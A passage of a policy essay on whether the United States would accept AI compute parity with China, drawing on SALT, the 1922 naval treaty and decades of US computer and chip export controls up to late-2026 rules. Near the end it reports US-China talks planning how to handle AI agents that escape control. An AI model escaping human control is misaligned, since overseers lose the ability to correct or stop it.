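In 1990 the Soviet Union had more weapons and made most of the cuts. In a compute agreement, the United States would be in that position. The nearest equivalent to the 1990 treaty today would be a Chinese promise to equalize ships and missiles in the western Pacific. An American negotiator could reasonably ask for this in exchange for chips, though it would be very hard to get.

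### Why compute differs from launchers

The number of nuclear weapons a country can deploy equals its number of launchers and bombers times the average number of weapons each carries. In mid-1974 the United States had 2,206 launchers and bombers with about 3.6 weapons each, and the Soviet Union had 2,375 with about 1.1 each. SALT I limited most of these launchers and bombers but not how many weapons each could carry. Having fewer launchers did not make it harder for American engineers to design a missile with more warheads.

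AI researchers use a similar measure called effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. But developers need chips to run the experiments that improve algorithms, so a limit on compute would also slow the algorithmic gains that were supposed to make up for it. In this respect, compute differs from the pattern of 1972 and 1990.

Compute more closely resembles the battleship tonnage of 1922. A designer could use extra tons for armor, guns or engines, and a navy could divide its total among a few large ships or many smaller ones. A country can likewise use its compute to train one very capable model or run many copies of an ordinary one. The 1922 negotiators limited both total tonnage and the size of each ship. The United States was allowed 525,000 tons in total and no more than 35,000 per replacement ship, so it could have 15 ships of the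 largest size, while Japan could have nine. An equivalent agreement for AI would limit both a country's total compute and its largest single cluster, which would leave less room for a qualitative lead than a limit on total compute alone.

The United States accepted that kind of limit against Japan only with a five-to-three advantage. A modern equivalent of the Navy's General Board might likewise prefer a fixed ratio in national compute to equality. China would dislike the ratio, as Japan did, but five to three would greatly improve its current position.

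### What could play the part of multiple warheads

Better algorithms are the obvious candidate for offsetting parity in compute. In mid-1974 the average American launcher or bomber carried about 3.3 times as many weapons as a Soviet one. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Dotterrer estimates, American developers would have to stay about 13 months ahead in algorithms for an advantage of that size (ln 3.3 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.09 years). To make up fully for losing a seven-to-one lead in compute, they would need to be about 21 months ahead. The overall American lead in models is about seven months, which at the same rate equals roughly a 1.9-fold advantage, and some of that lead comes from having more chips.

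An advantage in algorithms may also be harder to keep than one in warheads. The Soviet Union deployed MIRVs about five years after the United States did, while AI methods often spread in months. American intelligence could see the MIRV lead shrinking by watching Soviet missile tests, as it did in 1973. A Chinese company can test a better training method inside an ordinary data center, so the Pentagon might not know whether it still had the lead in algorithms that was meant to compensate for equal compute.

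Whether an agreement left chip design unrestricted would depend on what it counted. If it counted chips the way SALT I counted launchers, each country could replace old chips with faster ones. If American chips each did three times the work of Chinese ones, equal numbers would give the United States a three-to-one lead in computing power, as long as China could not buy or copy the better chips. Beijing would surely insist on counting performance instead. If the agreement used H100-equivalents, a faster chip would use up more of the allowance, and better design would mainly save electricity and money. Some advantages, such as memory bandwidth, would still go uncounted.

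None of these limits would restrict military data, which a rival cannot easily copy. The United States has two decades of it, but much comes from fighting insurgents and would be of little use in training a model to find Chinese destroyers. The strikes on Iran probably produced more relevant data. China has less experience of war but can collect data every day on the waters and airspace near Taiwan.

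The best substitute for a lead in compute is probably skill in using AI. All three earlier agreements left training and organization unrestricted, and Biddle's work on the Gulf War suggests that both greatly affect what a given technology achieves. A force that can install a new model in 30 days, and whose officers know when to distrust it, could get more from the same compute than a force without those skills. But the Pentagon would be relying on an advantage it has not measured. Moorer could count American warheads in 1972, whereas nobody has a comparable figure for how well the American and Chinese militaries use AI.

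The assurances the Chiefs asked for would be easiest to repeat in an agreement that equalized only national compute totals. The government could promise more intelligence on Chinese data centers, regular replacement of old chips, and money for research on algorithms and chip design. Stricter proposals would rule some of this out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft restricts research into better algorithms, and Plan A would have developers publish their methods. Under either, the Chiefs would lose much of the freedom to compete in quality that they demanded in 1972.

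### Whether superiority in AI loses its use

The freedom to keep improving weapons may not have been the main reason nuclear parity was acceptable. By the early 1970s, additional weapons were of very little use. Schlesinger recalled that in the 1960s planners wanted to be able to destroy between a fifth and a third of the Soviet population and between half and three-quarters of Soviet industry, partly because spending beyond that level would add rapidly less damage. In 1974, he said, the United States could still kill more than 30 percent of the population and destroy more than 75 percent of industry after absorbing a worse attack than the Pentagon thought possible. Neither country could hope to disarm the other with a first strike. On this account, Washington gave up superiority because superiority was no longer of much use, and the lead in MIRVs mainly helped to reassure the Joint Chiefs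 and the Senate.

Nobody has found a similar plateau for AI. Some military tasks clearly have one, such as searching satellite images for a limited number of ships. But if more compute keeps producing better weapons, better cyberattacks and better AI researchers, the leader would give up a useful advantage by accepting parity, however much compute both sides have. This is the strongest reason to doubt that the nuclear precedent applies.

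The Pentagon still cared about numbers at the nuclear plateau. The Chiefs argued in 1972 that superiority, equality and inferiority had a "political and psychological impact" as well as a military one. Schlesinger called it "impermissible" for the Soviet Union alone to be able to destroy the other side's land-based missiles, although he was confident that enough American forces would survive to retaliate. Officials insisted on equality in weapons they could hardly use, so they would probably insist on at least equality in AI, which they expect to use every day.

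The nuclear plateau also gives some protection against falling behind in AI. As long as each country's submarines can survive an attack and retaliate, neither country can safely destroy the other, even with a lead in AI. That would change if AI made the submarines easy to find. The protection is weaker for Taiwan, since a threat to start a nuclear war over the island might not be believable. Nuclear parity created the same problem for NATO in Europe, and the Pentagon answered it with the second offset.

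A government that did not know whether AI progress would plateau could agree to equal national compute for a short period and then reconsider. In 1972 the Joint Chiefs similarly asked for an interim agreement of no more than 30 months, but Nixon accepted five years. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, it would increase almost 16-fold in 30 months (3^2.5 ≈ 15.6), so even the term the Chiefs wanted would be long for a limit on compute.

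## How firmly Washington has held to a lead in computing

For much of the past fifty years, companies in the United States and allied countries made nearly all of the best computers, so Washington could decide largely by itself how much computing power its rivals bought, whereas it had to bargain with Moscow over missiles. Its export rules are therefore good evidence of how large a lead presidents insisted on when they had a choice. They wanted a lead throughout, but the size they accepted varied widely.

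### Supercomputers

An export threshold is a performance limit above which a company needs a license to sell a computer to certain countries. Officials rate each computer with a formula, and during the Cold War the rating was its processing data rate. In the early 1970s, according to the decision memorandum *U.S. Policy on the Export of Computers to Communist Countries*, the president raised the limit for sales under a simplified procedure from 8 million to 32 million bits per second.

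*U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc* reports that in 1984 CoCom, the committee that coordinated the embargo by the United States and its allies, raised its ceiling by half, to 48. The earlier ceiling must also have been 32, so the limit had apparently hardly moved in a decade of rapid progress in computers. CoCom also widened its embargo on designs and blueprints, and Pentagon official Richard Perle helped present that change. Together, the changes meant that the Soviet Union could buy somewhat better computers but would find it harder to learn how to make them.

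The Pentagon's scientists could be stricter than the White House about computer exports. In 1977 the American company Control Data wanted to sell Moscow a Cyber 76, and promised that its own technicians would run the machine. Time reported that Defense Department scientists became alarmed because the Pentagon and the NSA used an earlier model to decipher codes and track Soviet submarines. President Carter favored the sale at first, but his administration refused to license it.

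In the 1990s, U.S. officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996 they also sorted countries into four tiers. Allies in the first tier needed no license, and countries such as Iran in the fourth could buy almost nothing. China and Russia were in the third, where military buyers at first faced a lower MTOPS limit than civilian ones. The table uses figures from government auditors and from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress.

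| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | What the limit applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in China and Russia (military: 2,000) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers (military: 6,500) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in China and Russia |
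| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers |

Computer makers lobbied for higher limits, and in September 1993 President Clinton proposed the figures they had asked for, according to *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers*. The 1996 change, which Clinton had announced in October 1995, cut individual supercomputer licenses by almost 90 percent, Senator Thad Cochran told the Senate Subcommittee on International Security, Proliferation, and Federal Services.

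Between 1993 and early 2002, the US export-control limit on computer performance rose almost a thousandfold. The fastest supercomputer in the TOP500 ranking improved only about 120-fold between June 1993 and November 2001, so the limit rose about eight times as much. To keep rivals a constant distance behind, the limit would have had to rise only about as fast as the best machine. Part of the difference arose because the 1993 limit was already out of date, and the rest reduced the lead that the limit was meant to protect.

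Washington loosened its limits on computer exports partly because they had stopped working. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called them ineffective because buyers could link many uncontrolled machines into a cluster. Builders had used readily available parts to reach about 70,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), when the limit was 28,000. A month after the report, President Clinton raised the limit to 85,000. His administration would have preferred to drop most controls on computer hardware, according to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*.

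In 2002, President George W. Bush raised the limit on computers that China could buy without a license to 190,000 MTOPS. The increase rested on a prediction that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would soon be widely available, but GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of the ten companies the White House had named was making such a server. Defense officials told GAO that the administration had based the limit on the market and on what it thought it could control, not on military uses. Individual computers within the new limit could meet 98 percent of the Pentagon's own military computing requirements. The other 2 percent may have included the most sensitive work, but an Energy Department study had found in 2001 that machines of only 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers.

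### Two generations ahead

Officials had a clearer margin in mind for chipmaking equipment. An earlier 2002 GAO report, also titled *Export Controls*, found that in practice they tried to keep China at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the world's best production. Jake Sullivan later called this approach a "sliding scale," because the permitted level rose as the best factories improved.

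The Departments of Commerce, Defense and State denied that American policy aimed for a two-generation gap. Yet a senior Commerce official had described the practice to the auditors in 2001 and confirmed it after leaving office. Commerce's reply to the report also acknowledged that the department limited certain exports to technology two generations behind. The regulations did not mention such a gap, so companies could not tell why the government refused one license and approved another.

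Washington did not keep the two-generation lead in chipmaking that its officials wanted. In 1986 China's factories were seven to ten years behind American ones. By 2001 they could make chips with features of 0.18 microns (thousandths of a millimeter), against 0.13 microns in the United States, a gap of two years or less. American allies, which did not share Washington's concern, were also selling China equipment. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that China was still one generation behind, so for at least six years the United States had held only about half the lead it sought.

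### The 2022 chip rules

In October 2022 the Biden administration replaced the sliding scale with a fixed limit. It restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded a set computing speed and could exchange data quickly with other chips. The government now measures that speed by total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The limit was 4,800, just below the rating of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. The H100 is rated at about 15,800. If the limit stays at 4,800 while American chips improve, the gap between the best American chips and those that can be sold to China will grow every year without any change to the rule.

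Kevin Wolf, a former export-control official, explained the change in purpose to Schneider and Zhang (2022) in *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*. Older rules had usually covered items identifiably connected to a weapon, such as chips hardened against radiation. The new rules restricted ordinary commercial chips because an economy with enough of them can modernize its armed forces. Wolf also said that the Defense, State and Energy Departments must clear such a rule before Commerce can publish it. The Pentagon therefore agreed to the text, but its clearance does not show whether it wanted the largest possible lead or would have accepted a smaller one.

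William Reinsch, a trade specialist, criticized the speech in which Sullivan had announced the new approach. He thought the approach ignored the cost to American companies that pay for innovation with export revenue. In CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*, he warned that it abandoned a long-standing preference for "higher fences" around fewer items. Nvidia soon designed chips for China that calculated just as fast but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 Commerce closed this loophole by replacing the test of data exchange with one based on a chip's performance relative to its area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes.

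### The H200 decision

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 was nearly six times as powerful as the H20, the best chip Nvidia could previously sell to China, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). The H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell series, which Trump kept off the Chinese market. That was a smaller lead than the couple of generations Sullivan had already thought too small.

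In January 2026 the Commerce Department added a condition close to a numerical margin, under which a company could sell China at most half as many of a given chip as it sold to American customers. The limit applied to each chip separately and did not restrict either country's total compute. American companies were mostly buying newer chips by then, so the cap held China to well under half of their total chip purchases.

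Neither the Pentagon nor the intelligence agencies appear to have published an assessment of the H200 decision. In his strategy a month later, Hegseth still listed AI computing among America's core advantages. A federal prosecutor in Texas gave the bluntest official description of the chip shortly before Trump's announcement, when he called H200s "the building blocks of AI superiority" in announcing a case against men accused of smuggling them to China.

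China has bought few H200 chips. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could get with a license, and described "a paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own, according to The Straits Times.

### The rule on rented chips

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department released a rule aimed at chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that these rentals had grown as Washington tightened its controls, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become some of the largest importers of American AI chips. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world now needs a license if the center will give a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote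 Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the equivalent as about 750 H100s, a conversion it attributes to TechCrunch.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the limit covers linked data centers together, so a company can't avoid it by splitting its work between neighboring buildings. Chips already installed can also need a license if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers. Data centers that already exceeded the limit had 90 days to get a license, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Using rented chips to train models for Chinese companies also requires a license.

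ChinaTalk estimates that China uses about a million H100-equivalents abroad. If that is right, Chinese companies would need to spread them across more than 1,300 separate, unlinked data centers to keep each one below the limit. If the rule cut off all of those chips, the American lead in national totals would rise from about five to one, counting rented chips, to about seven to one.

Commerce said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that the administration had been divided over whether to issue the rule. The secretary of defense is a member of the council, and the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs advise it, but the announcement does not give their individual positions.

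The rule might not survive a court challenge. Commerce used to tell companies that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, and it had supported a bill giving it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. A later president could also withdraw the rule. The rule itself formally rescinded the Biden administration's plan for worldwide chip licensing, which Commerce had never enforced.

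### Two readings of the H200 sale

FDD sees the H200 sale as a concession that sets a bad precedent for future negotiations. On this reading, Trump showed that a president can trade part of the lead for money and better relations with Beijing, without any published finding that the military could spare it. A president willing to sell some of the lead for 25 percent of the revenue might give up more for a verified limit on a dangerous technology.

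Others can read the decision as consistent with a policy of staying ahead. Trump allowed the sale of an older chip but withheld the best ones, and less than a year later his administration moved to cut off a much larger source of Chinese compute. Bessent was still calling for the United States to stay ahead. Presidents had also let Beijing buy older computers throughout the 1990s while trying to keep an advantage.

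The second reading fits the whole record better, though that depends on how many chips are sold. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so a million H200s would replace all the chips that China rents. To match the United States' total computing power through purchases alone, China would need more than 12 million H200s, even if the United States added nothing. The sale is good evidence that Trump will accept a smaller lead, but weak evidence that he would accept having no lead or would ever limit American computing. Selling chips to China takes none away from American companies, and he can stop issuing licenses.

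### Who could block an agreement

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the executive branch decides which chips need a license and who gets one. A president could therefore bring China much closer to parity without asking Congress. But the act covers exports and does not let him limit how many chips SpaceX installs in Tennessee. An agreement that limited American compute would almost certainly need a law to enforce it, even if the president could sign it alone.

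Congress has used the annual defense authorization acts to slow presidents from loosening limits on computer exports. The act for fiscal year 1998 made exporters give notice before shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to China or Russia. The secretaries of defense, state, energy and commerce could each force a license review by objecting within ten days. The president also had to justify every higher limit to Congress and wait six months before it took effect, a period Congress later shortened to 60 days. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 to keep these rules.

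They had little effect on the limits. Auditors found in 2000, in 2002 and again in GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) that the White House had not met the act's requirements, yet every increase in the table went into effect. Recent efforts in Congress have also not given it a veto over chip exports. In December 2025 negotiators left out of the defense bill a proposal that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. The next month a House committee advanced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block chip exports much as it can block arms sales.

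The Joint Chiefs have no veto, and they and the CIA have only nonvoting representatives on the committees that settle disputes over individual licenses. But federal law lets each chief make recommendations to Congress after informing the secretary of defense, and senators would certainly ask for the Chiefs' views on a treaty. Nixon wanted their support in 1972 for that reason. If a chairman testified that equal compute would endanger the defense of Taiwan, he would give wavering senators an easy reason to vote no. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so 34 senators can defeat one even if all 100 vote.

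### Would compute count as armaments?

A president might try to avoid the Senate with an executive agreement. Section 2573 of Title 22 of the US Code, which dates from the 1961 law that created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, restricts that option. No action taken under a statute may oblige the country to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" without a treaty or further legislation. Legislation needs only a majority in each house, though a filibuster can raise the requirement in the Senate to 60 votes. Congress approved the 1972 Interim Agreement this way, by joint resolution.

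The law does not define armaments, so a president's lawyers could argue that chips are ordinary commercial goods. American companies own most of them, and the government licenses their sale under the rules for products with both civilian and military uses, which are separate from the weapons list. As Wolf said of the 2022 restrictions, nobody had modified the chips for military use.

Opponents could answer that the same law describes arms control as covering "armaments of all kinds," and that Hegseth treats computing as a military advantage. They could also argue that, even if computing is not an armament, the agreement would limit the armed forces themselves, since the Pentagon plans to rent much of its computing from private companies. The case for applying the law is very strong for a limit on military holdings, which would restrict equipment the forces use. It is fairly strong for a limit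 on national totals and weakest for a limit on the largest cluster, which might leave the military with all the compute it wanted. A court might never decide the question, since judges usually leave such disputes to Congress and the president.

A president could also announce a non-binding limit, which would probably fall outside the law because it would not oblige the country to do anything. In 1991 George H. W. Bush withdrew most of America's short-range nuclear weapons this way, and Moscow responded with cuts of its own. Bush could order the withdrawal because the government owned the weapons. A president could likewise limit the Pentagon's own chips, but a voluntary limit on national compute would depend on private companies choosing not to build data centers.

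### The talks of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, met for 12 hours in New York and agreed to hold regular talks on AI. They planned a line for reporting incidents, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. Bessent said the next step was to agree on how to handle AI agents that escape control and terrorists or criminals who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In November he said the two countries expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

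After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent reported an understanding on human involvement in military decisions. No written statement released after the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. That makes it less firm than the understanding Biden and Xi reached in November 2024 that humans would keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, which the White House published. The new understanding covers more than nuclear weapons, but neither government has defined how much a person must do to count as involved, so an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets might qualify.

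The understanding would not stop the Pentagon from using as much compute as it liked. On September 30, Hegseth had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. After the summit, Trump said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, but that he would reject any that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). A cap on American data centers would be hard to reconcile with that condition. By the start of December, neither government had announced a limit on compute or said it was discussing one.
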